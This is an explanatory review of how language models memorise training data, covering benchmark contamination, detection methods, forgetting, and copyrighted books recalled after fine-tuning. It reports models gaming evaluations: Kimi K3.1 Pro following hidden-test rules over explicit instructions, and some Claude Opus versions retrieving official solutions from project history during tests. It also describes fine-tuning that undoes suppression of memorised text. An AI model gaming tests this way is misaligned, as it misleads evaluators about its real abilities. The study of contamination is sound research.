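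*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) correlated the probability a Pythia model gave each training passage with the passage's position in the training order. The results for single passages were noisy, but across many passages the later ones clearly had higher probabilities. The probabilities from a second Pythia model, trained independently on data in a different order, showed almost no correlation with the first model's order. The correlation was strong enough to link fine-tuned models to their base models, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 models based on Pythia or OLMo.

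Both kinds of result can be correct if they measure different things. A slight rise in probability that is visible only as an average over many passages will seldom change whether a model can recite a particular one, so a test that counts recited passages can miss the rise. Training order should also matter less for heavily repeated text, because its copies are usually scattered throughout training. Wei and colleagues found such a large effect partly because they confined every copy to one period.

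Besides recency, the stage of training at which a model sees a text matters. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that models absorb text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. One possible reason is that earlier in training, a model hasn't learned enough about language to store a passage. Text absorbed at the 10–20% stage can still fade during the remaining 80–90% of training.

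### How predictable the text is

When a model already gives the correct next token a high probability, the loss on that token is close to zero, and training on it changes the weights very little. The model can therefore reproduce predictable text easily even if it learned little from that particular text.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* tested this by changing how much the prompt revealed about the planted code. When the code was visible in the prompt, the model could copy it, and even many repetitions produced little memorisation. When the code was blanked out, the model could produce it only from its weights, and memorisation was much stronger. Disguised versions, such as the code written in binary, generally gave results in between, although they contained all the information needed to work out the code. Memorisation therefore depends on how well the model can predict the code from the prompt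 in practice. These were small fine-tuning experiments, and the effect may differ in size during pretraining.

Hubble tested whether fame alone makes a book easier to memorise. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books into the training data, expecting the popular ones to be memorised better because the rest of the corpus discusses them more. The 1-billion-weight model memorised both about equally, and the 8-billion-weight model memorised the popular ones only slightly better. This suggests that copies and near-copies explain more of the difference in memorisation between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* than discussion of the books does.

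### Why a fact needs more than one wording

Repeating a sentence during training helps a model recite it, but the model may still fail to answer questions about its content. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each including details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

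A companion paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series (2023) reports that when each person had one biography with fixed wording, the models memorised the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in random order. Larger models and longer training did not fix the low accuracy with the fixed biographies.

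The difference comes from which clues the model learns to use. In a fixed biography, the same sentences always precede a person's employer, so the model can predict the employer from all of that text, but a question supplies only the name. When the wording and order vary, the name becomes the only reliable clue, so training links each detail to it. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by examining the model's internal signals at the person's name. A simple classifier could read nearly all the details from those signals when the model had been trained on varied biographies, but not when it had been trained on fixed ones.

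A model can learn to answer questions about a private fact that appears in only one form because of how the training data describes other people. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, varied biographies of some people improved the model's answers about people who had only one biography. In another experiment, they included questions about half the people in the pretraining data, and the model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even though each person had a single biography.

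*FictionalQA* found a similar pattern with more natural text. The researchers trained existing models either on news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, or on terse fact sheets about them. Models trained on the fact sheets nearly memorized them but improved least on multiple-choice questions, while models trained on the varied documents improved most. The comparison is imperfect because there were far fewer fact sheets, so the models saw each one more often. Accuracy also rose on questions about events the researchers had left out of training, so some of the gain came from learning what the invented material was like in general.

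Hubble adds evidence from pretraining. When biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-weight model trained on reworded versions was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. Rewording can thus weaken a model's memory of a passage while strengthening its memory of the fact. A developer could remove every near-copy from a corpus and still leave dozens of independent accounts of the same divorce, which would be well suited to teaching a model about it.

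### How much a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li also estimated how much a model can store in their 2024 experiments. They measured knowledge in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Their invented birth dates had 67,200 possible values, so each date contained about 16 bits. A full set of details came to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name. They increased the number of people until the models could learn no more, and found a limit of about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the models stored only about 1 bit per weight.

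At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 16 billion bits. Spread evenly over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is

16,000,000,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.001 bits per token

An article of 1,000 tokens would get about one bit, which is too little to record even a birth month.

Morris and colleagues measured a limit of 3.6 bits per weight, which would raise the figure to about 0.002 bits per token. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a limit of 0.78 bits per weight with random labels, which would lower it to about 0.0004.

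Much of the corpus needs no separate storage because the same grammar and common phrases recur in millions of documents. A model also has plenty of room for a few complete works. If a novel of 100,000 tokens needs 2 bits per token beyond general knowledge of English, the whole book takes 200,000 bits, or about a thousandth of 1% of the model's capacity. Limited capacity prevents a model from keeping everything, but it doesn't rule out keeping a particular book.

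### Why some rare content may be worth keeping

A model that memorised only frequent content might be less accurate. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) draws on Vitaly Feldman's 2020 argument about long-tailed data, in which a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. If a training set contains just one example of each rare kind, a learning algorithm can't distinguish a mistake from the only example of a real category. Ignoring all such examples would avoid memorising some mistakes, but the model would then do badly on future cases from every rare category. If those categories together account for many future cases, memorising the examples improves accuracy, even though some of them are wrong.

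Feldman's argument holds even if a model memorises only small parts of a passage. To answer a question about a rare disease, for example, it may need to remember only one symptom, which takes a few bits. The Hubble results also suggest that models retain very little of most text that appears only once. But the argument does imply that preventing all memorisation would make models less useful. A private detail on a single web page can be indistinguishable during training from a rare but useful fact, so a method that suppresses all rare content would probably lose both.

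## Test questions in the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Models retain popular benchmarks easily because many websites host copies, discussions and worked solutions. This can raise a model's scores without improving its ability. In November 2026, researchers reported that a newly released base model could recite 158 of the 164 problems in a standard programming test and their reference solutions.

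### How the questions get in

Most benchmarks are public so that anyone can run them, and a web crawl can collect the questions and answers from any site that hosts a copy. Sometimes the answers were online before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software, takes its tasks from changes that public projects had already accepted. Daniel Vaughan (2026) notes that those changes are in the training data of every frontier model. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. A new benchmark may therefore contain questions that have been online for years.

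Developers can also add test questions to the training data themselves. Many use existing models to write practice problems, and a model that has memorised a benchmark may produce one of its questions or a close variant. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that some developers may also include test questions deliberately to rank higher on a leaderboard.

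A search for identical thirteen-unit runs, like the Metis-1.6 check, can miss reworded material. Suppose a test asks, "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70. How many rolls are left?" A forum post might read, "Seventy rolls have gone from a batch of twelve trays, eight to a tray, so 26 remain." The post contains the answer but shares no such run with the question. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, list other material that exact matching can miss, including fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic variants. Searching for shorter runs finds more of this material but also flags unrelated text that shares a common phrase.

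### Training on a test and tuning towards it

A developer can also raise a benchmark score without using the benchmark's questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for benchmark contamination. Benchmaxxing includes writing similar questions for training, training the model to use the test's answer format, and guessing what the test's grader rewards. Filtering every copy of the test out of the training data would prevent contamination but not benchmaxxing.

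LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a possible example of test questions in training data. In 2,544 runs on biology tasks, Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and spent much of its reasoning on what the question's author wanted. This suggests that its developers trained it against automatic graders, but a model can pick up this habit without having seen any of the test questions.

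Small changes to a familiar test can expose contamination or tuning. The benchmark MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, and updates the solutions and tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Contamination or tuning could explain the drops, but the altered tasks may just be harder. To find out whether they are, researchers would need to test a model that had never trained on DeepSWE or anything like it.

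### Models that recite the rest of a test

Researchers usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples and a new question, then stopping it once it has answered. Qin and colleagues found more direct evidence by letting each model keep writing until it reached a length limit. They then compared the extra text with the rest of the benchmark, excluding the question and solved examples in the prompt.

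An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. The team ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases or different programs that also worked.

They tested four public base models from Chinese companies on 20 benchmarks. Baidu released one of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, on 5 November 2026. According to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), Baidu's own evaluation put it ahead of the other three models in several areas. The table shows how much each model leaked from six of the benchmarks.

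| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
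| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

In several examples, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited questions in the order of the original test. After answering HumanEval problem 66, it wrote out problems 67 to 70 with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble". In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions matched completely. Scattered forum posts would be unlikely to teach a model that order, so the model probably trained on copies of the test files. Baidu may not have included them on purpose, since a crawl can also collect such files. The leak appears to date from pretraining, because Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the released weights as the checkpoint from the end of pretraining.

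The WinoGrande matches are not evidence that the models trained on the test questions. The benchmark pairs sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can produce the other without having seen it in training. All four models had similar shares of matches, including the two with few on other benchmarks.

Low figures in the table don't prove the training data was free of test questions. The models were limited to 256 tokens after an MMLU question, compared with 4,096 after a GPQA one, so the check may have missed more of MMLU. The strict rule also misses items when two versions of a dataset have different reference solutions. For example, HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with that dataset's own solutions.

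### The Anti-Hack score

To estimate how much a benchmark result depends on leaked items, Qin and colleagues define the Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked item as wrong:

*Anti-Hack score* = *points from items that did not leak* / *number of items in the whole test*

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base originally solved all 164 HumanEval problems. It leaked 158 of them, and without credit for those its score is 6 out of 164, or 3.66%. Its average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base fell from 80.01 to 75.03, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. More than a third of those last two losses comes from the false matches in WinoGrande.

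The Anti-Hack score counts every leaked problem as unsolved, so 3.66% is a lower bound on what the model would have scored without the leak. The model could probably have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them. The score is a lower bound only if the check finds every leak. On HumanEval+, where the strict rule missed most leaks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base still has an Anti-Hack score of 78.66%.

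According to the published figures, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 155 of the 448 questions in GPQA. It answered about 76% of those correctly, but only about 50% of the other 293. The three rival models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so its lead appears to come from questions it had memorised. On GSM8K, however, it solved about 86% of the problems it did not leak, slightly more than any rival managed on the whole test. Some of that success may come from memorisation that the check missed, but it may also reflect real skill.

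Contamination in a base model also affects research that builds on it. Baidu offers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base as "a clean research baseline", meaning a single checkpoint from which researchers can compare training methods. If they tested those methods on GSM8K, a higher score might mean only that a method had made the model better at retrieving answers it had already learned.

### Contaminating a test on purpose

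Qin and colleagues could not see the models' training data, so they could not relate the leaks to the number of copies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled that number in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

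Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test did little better than models trained on clean data. At about 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near its maximum. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers reduced accuracy to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere.

The threshold of about 100 copies is unlikely to hold for large models. The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies are about 2% of the training data for the largest model in the study and about 20% for the smallest. In Baidu's corpus of 33.5 trillion tokens, they would be about 0.0004%. However, larger models in the study gained more from the same number of copies.

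A single copy of the test in the training data lowered the loss on it but barely changed accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that training on the clean corpus could reach, and almost all the contaminated models fell below it. That estimate extrapolates a long way from very small models, but the result fits the Hubble finding that it takes fewer copies to lower a model's loss on a text than to make the model recite it.

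Long answers are harder to recite than short ones, because one wrong token can throw off the rest of a memorised solution. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 has a 37% chance of producing 100 tokens without an error, but only a 2% chance of producing 400. When the team used sampling instead of greedy decoding, the largest model trained on 316 copies lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens. Scores are therefore probably easier to inflate on a multiple-choice test, which needs only a single letter per answer, than on a test that requires long answers.

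### Rules from hidden tests

Test material can also enter the training data during post-training. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. If K3.1 Pro can provide information about a test that K3 can't, that information probably came from post-training.

Terminal-Bench gives models tasks to carry out on a computer and checks the results with tests the models cannot see. In a November 2026 report, R40 Research found that the newer Kimi model presented rules from these hidden tests as its own instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while Kimi K3 never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the newer model still followed the hidden-test rule.

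Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt at each task. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a possible hidden rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1. When the team prompted the models to list the instructions they had received, Kimi K3.1 Pro included a possible hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, and Kimi K3 on 6. One task was to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Its instructions gave no vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four that the hidden test checks.

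An automatic judge decided which statements counted, and it may have mistaken good guesses for recall. For example, books on harmony give standard vocal ranges, so a model could supply them from general knowledge. A model that writes down more assumptions also gives the judge more chances to find a match. The 6 tasks flagged for Kimi K3 might show how often such mistakes happen, or they might be real recall. The difference between 9 tasks and 1 is unlikely to be chance, since a gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time if both models were equally prone to such statements. R40's edited tasks are stronger evidence, because a model that is only guessing should follow an explicit instruction over its guess.

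The experiments do not show how the model learned the rules. The developers may have trained it on text that contained the tests, or on example answers from another model that had already learned the rules. They may also have used the tests to grade its answers during reinforcement learning, so it could have learned the rules from its rewards even if they never appeared in its training text.

### How reinforcement learning hides the evidence

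Many detection methods look for signs that a model is more confident on questions it has trained on. Wang and colleagues tested ten methods on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of worked solutions that included half the questions from each of six benchmarks, then checked whether each method could tell that half from the other. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random question from the training half than to one from the other half (50% for guessing).

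Contamination raised the model's average score from 38.4% to 47.2%, and some methods could detect it at first. The best one, which assumes access to similar training data, had an AUROC of 89%, and a simple method based on the loss had 75%. After a short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions, these figures fell to 80% and 61%, but the contaminated model kept much of its advantage. It averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had clean training throughout.

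Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far one update can move the model. Their mathematical analysis suggests that clipping narrows the gap between the probabilities of correct answers to seen and unseen questions. When they removed clipping, the loss-based method still had an AUROC of about 73%. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, since the model's scores stayed high.

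Contamination was even harder to detect when it happened in the last stage of training. The team fine-tuned four reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen, which removed the difference in confidence that the methods rely on. Some of these results are noisy because two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each.

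Song and colleagues looked for memorized test questions without using probabilities. They had one copy of a model pass a question to another copy, either in full or as one or more versions with parts missing and irrelevant text added. They argue that if the garbled versions lead to more correct answers than the full question, fragments of the test are probably triggering the model's memory of it. They found such gains in multiple models. However, several garbled versions may also help by presenting the problem in different ways, and the study used only 100 questions.

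### Protecting a benchmark

The most reliable protection is to keep the questions private, because a crawler can't collect unpublished text. A test can be hidden from a model during a task and still be public. Terminal-Bench hides its tests this way, but outside researchers could still read them and compare them with Kimi K3.1 Pro's output. Private questions have drawbacks too, because outsiders can't check them for errors, and anyone who tests a commercial model through its developer's service has to send the questions to that developer.

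Another option is to write new questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks written from scratch for existing software projects and never added to the projects' public code. This prevents solutions from reaching training data the way SWE-bench solutions do, but only until people start to publish solutions to the new tasks. New questions also don't stop a model from finding an answer during the test. Daniel Vaughan cites an audit of SWE-bench in which some versions of Claude Opus recovered the official solution from a project's stored history in about 18–25% of their passing attempts.

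Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones, and it fully exposed the memorisation in the MATH experiments. But those models had almost no mathematical ability. A capable model may solve many altered questions by reasoning, so a small drop in its score does not rule out contamination.

Some benchmark authors put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find those files and discard them. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. But the method works only if developers search for the string, and it misses copies of the questions that leave the string out.

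Qin and colleagues want developers to publish scores adjusted for contamination and decontamination reports, which describe how the developers searched for test questions and what they found. Such a report needs to state its matching rule, since the share of HumanEval+ found in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's output was 6% under one rule and 99% under another. Outsiders can check a report only if they can search the training data or at least test the base model, and the companies with the strongest models generally release neither.

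## Whether later training erases earlier content

When a developer finds test questions or private details in its training data, later training may already have erased them from the model. The Hubble checkpoints offer some evidence for this, since a model's memory of a passage fades once the passage stops appearing in training. But the content may still be in the weights, where ordinary prompts can't retrieve it. Experiments on continued training support both possibilities, and the results depend heavily on when researchers test the model and what they do to it beforehand.

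### Forgetting during pretraining

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, first released in 2024, that later training can make a model forget earlier data. They took questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, added some to the training data 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and held out 10,000. They measured the benefit of contamination as the model's accuracy on the added questions minus its accuracy on the held-out ones.

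That benefit can be very large when training is short. A common rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained at that ratio, correctly answered 52% of the questions it had not seen, 68% of those it had seen 4 times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. Longer training reduced the benefit. In a model with 124 million weights, 12 copies of a question raised the score by 18 points at twice the recommended ratio but had no measurable effect at 15 times.

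In those runs the copies were scattered throughout training, so dilution and forgetting both played a part. To isolate forgetting, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies in one early stretch of training, then continued on fresh text. After 20 more tokens per weight, every group of added questions still had an accuracy advantage. After 100, none did, not even the group with 144 copies. The researchers call this contamination "completely forgotten", meaning that the difference in accuracy had disappeared. Fresh text mattered, because when the model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, its loss on the added questions stayed lower than on the unseen ones.

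The team also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a larger model, a partly trained OLMo with 7 billion weights. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared during the next 13% of the remaining training. Two of the benchmarks kept an advantage of about 2 points. A version with about a sixth as many weights needed only about a sixth as many tokens to forget as much. Larger models may therefore need proportionally more clean training to forget the same material.

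Weight decay explains part of this forgetting. Raising it made the models forget faster, but they always forgot faster than weight decay shrank the earlier updates. Bordt and colleagues estimate from training settings that the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had shrunk to almost nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a typical weight decay, they estimate the same for the first 10%. They infer that these models have probably forgotten their earliest data, but acknowledge that this data can still influence the final model through later updates.

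### What remains after 144 copies

*Train Once, Answer All*, which Bordt also led, repeated the experiment on an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on about 140 tokens per weight. With copies spread throughout training, 4 copies raised accuracy by about 1 point and 144 copies by 19. In the earlier model of similar size, trained on 20 tokens per weight, the gains were about 16 and 43 points. The two studies formatted the questions differently, so the comparison is approximate.

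Another set of questions appeared only in an early stretch of training, as in the original experiment. The benefit again shrank, but the questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage after training on another 100 tokens per weight. The paper concludes that models may not entirely forget contamination this heavy.

The questions with 4 copies also kept a significant advantage, while those with 12 and 36 copies did not. Repetition can't explain that order, and the authors suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically from the start. They offer this explanation only for the 4-copy group, but a similar difference could have inflated or hidden the effect at 144 copies. The results also use 90% intervals, which exclude zero about one time in ten when there is no effect. The same groups could be scored with the matching OLMo 2 model, which went through the same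 training without the added questions. If that model also did better on the 144-copy group, the remaining advantage would be weak evidence of memory.

Both studies measured the models during pretraining. Neither went on to post-train them to see whether the lost benefit would return.

### Contamination that returns after post-training

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) took four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights, and continued pretraining each in two separate runs on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. One run included five copies each of the GSM8K test and MBPP, a test of short Python programs, in its first 2 billion tokens, while the other contained neither test.

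In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the contaminated version's scores jumped when it was trained on the test questions, then fell back to the level of the uncontaminated version. By the end of pretraining, the four contaminated models had little or no consistent advantage. A developer who tested the models then would have concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then post-trained both versions of each model on the benchmarks' separate training questions, which contained no test items. The contaminated models moved ahead again, by about 4 points at most. Their lead exceeded 2 points in every reported case except the smallest Qwen model after fine-tuning for GSM8K. Since both versions received the same clean post-training, the contaminated models probably still held something from the test questions.

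The team compared two kinds of post-training, using roughly the same number of updates for each. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, they wrote sixteen answers to each question, and simple rules rewarded correct and properly formatted ones. Supervised fine-tuning usually produced the larger advantage on the leaked tests, though the smallest Qwen model was again the exception.

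The methods differed more on tests that had not leaked. These were HumanEval for programming and GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K questions, for mathematics. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models gained almost no extra advantage on either. This suggests that fine-tuning had brought back knowledge of particular questions. If the leaked copies had only taught the models the test's format, the contaminated models should have gained an advantage on GSMPlus too.

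After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on tests that had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into general skill. They suspect that the quality of the leaked solutions and the use of the exact test prompt both helped. However, remembering a GSM8K question may help a model answer the altered version in GSMPlus, so GSMPlus can't fully separate skill from memory. HumanEval is better evidence because it isn't derived from MBPP.

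The study compared models of different sizes by subtracting each contaminated model's advantage on GSMPlus from its advantage on GSM8K. For example, a contaminated model that leads its uncontaminated twin by 3 points on GSM8K and 1 point on GSMPlus has a difference of 2. This difference grew with model size after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it shrank with size and became negative. The trend is tentative because it is based on only four models from two families.

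These are small effects, and the error bars cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, if two models each answer about 60% correctly, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 3.7 points either way for the difference between them, so a 2-point lead could be chance in any single comparison. The formula probably overstates this margin, because it treats the two scores as independent although both models answer the same questions. But it leaves out variation between training runs, and two models can score differently just because they received the same data in a different random order. The best evidence that the advantage is real is that it appeared in nearly every comparison, though these comparisons share the same few pairs of pretrained models. Repeating the runs with new random seeds would make the result much more secure.

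The finding is consistent with the earlier work on forgetting. After the leak, the models were trained on about 23 billion clean tokens, or between 6 and 46 per weight depending on model size. Bordt and colleagues found no remaining accuracy benefit after 100 tokens per weight. Kocyigit and Yildirim also used a low learning rate, which slows the decay of earlier updates. Their experiment shows that a benefit can disappear from test scores well before the model has lost what produced it. It doesn't show whether the content would also have returned after much longer training.

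### Books recalled after training on other books

Fine-tuning can bring back long passages as well as test answers. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 30 of these books, they had fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, they had fine-tuned them only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

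Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the summaries in its own words and never matched more than 26 consecutive words of a book. Afterwards, the models produced long stretches of the originals, including one of more than 460 words. After training on Murakami's novels, GPT-4o reproduced substantial parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*. That text isn't in Murakami's novels, so the models must have learned such passages before fine-tuning.

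The team fine-tuned models on two other datasets to find out what was responsible, and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's, while machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works by reconnecting a model with material from its pretraining, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories.

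Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives reasons to doubt that explanation. Training on real literature might also make a model better at turning a summary into literary prose. Woolf's novels are both familiar to the models and well written, so this comparison can't separate the two causes. Good novels published after the models' training cutoff could, because they wouldn't overlap with pretraining.

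Training on the synthetic stories, which served as a control, also had some effect. GPT-4o's longest match with *The Handmaid's Tale* stayed at 18 words, but Gemini produced a matching passage of 64 words and DeepSeek one of 90, lengths that are hard to explain by chance. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar text may therefore also help a model reproduce a memorised book, though less effectively.

### How much of the book comes back

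Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. This figure is the share of a book's words that fall within any match of at least five consecutive words, pooled over many outputs for each passage. It doesn't mean that a model wrote out that much of the book in order, because the matches can be scattered among text that isn't in the book. A reader would need the book to find and arrange them.

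Averaged over the three models, this coverage was 35.2% for books by the author used in fine-tuning and 48.5% for books by other authors. The table shows the lengths of the matches counted in those averages.

| Length of match | Share of covered words, other authors | Share of covered words, same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
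| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Most of the coverage therefore comes from very short matches. For books by other authors, average coverage was 48.5%, and 5.6% of that is less than 3% of a book. This is a rough estimate of how much was reproduced in passages of 50 words or more.

A few books are very different. GPT-4o covered 91.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and matches of at least 50 words made up 68.9% of the book. Matches that long made up 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. An accumulation of stock phrases can't explain these results.

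The short matches are much weaker evidence. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues name this paper as one of four that overstate extraction and criticise its use of short sequences without a matched comparison. Cooper notes in the later critique that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Liu and colleagues reported coverage of 20–51% although no output contained a match of more than 20 words with the passage it was meant to expand.

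The prompts can also produce matches that don't come from memory. A summary supplies names, events and their order, and sometimes phrases from the original. Liu and colleagues discarded any stretch of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can still build a matching phrase from words scattered across the summary. If a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to a marsh, a model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without remembering the book.

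Two checks in the current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* address part of this criticism. The first compared the models' outputs with unrelated books and found average coverage of 11.1%, well below the main results. But a summary of one book doesn't supply the names and events of another, so this check can't measure how much the summaries revealed. The second found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its source passage and the longest match a model produced. This supports the view that the long passages are genuine extraction, which Cooper already accepts, but it doesn't test the short ones. The paper still lacks a control that runs the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

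The models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one in the summary. This happened in 39.9% of matches longer than 20 words with GPT-4o, 21.1% with Gemini and 14.3% with DeepSeek. This makes the long passages more convincing evidence of memorisation, because a model can't easily assemble a passage from a summary of something else. The recalled passages also tended to resemble the prompt in subject or style, so the fine-tuned models may reach memorised text through its meaning as well as its opening words.

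The long passages show that ordinary post-training had left memorised text in place, but how much of an average book the models can recall is still uncertain.

### Post-training as suppression

Researchers can't tell how much the three commercial-scale models could recall before post-training. They can measure this for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta released both the base model and the assistant version. Liu and colleagues measured recall of the same books at three stages.

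Coverage by the base model reached 92.0%, with matches of up to 2,680 words. In the assistant version, it fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. The lower end is close to the 11.1% that the other models reached by chance with unrelated books. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami's novels then raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning data was in English.

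These percentages include short matches, so they don't measure precisely how much memory survived. But the fine-tuning data didn't contain the books, so the rise after fine-tuning is hard to explain if Meta's post-training had erased them. Post-training had mostly taught the model to respond differently, which suppressed the memorized text, and fine-tuning weakened that suppression.

Fine-tuning had produced a similar effect before. Cooper says that in 2024 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Customers who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes might therefore accidentally undo some suppression. For example, if a company trains a writing assistant on one author's style, the assistant could start to reproduce another author's sentences.

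Suppression can also happen outside the weights. Gemini sometimes returned an empty response with a notice naming the book and giving recitation as the reason it had stopped. Such a filter can block a passage even when the model generates it, so some of Gemini's low scores may be due to the filter. Removing the filter would expose the passage without any change to the model.

### Lost access and lost content

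If a model's weights still hold some content but the usual prompts no longer elicit it, the model has lost access to that content. The content itself is lost when nothing specific to it remains in the weights.

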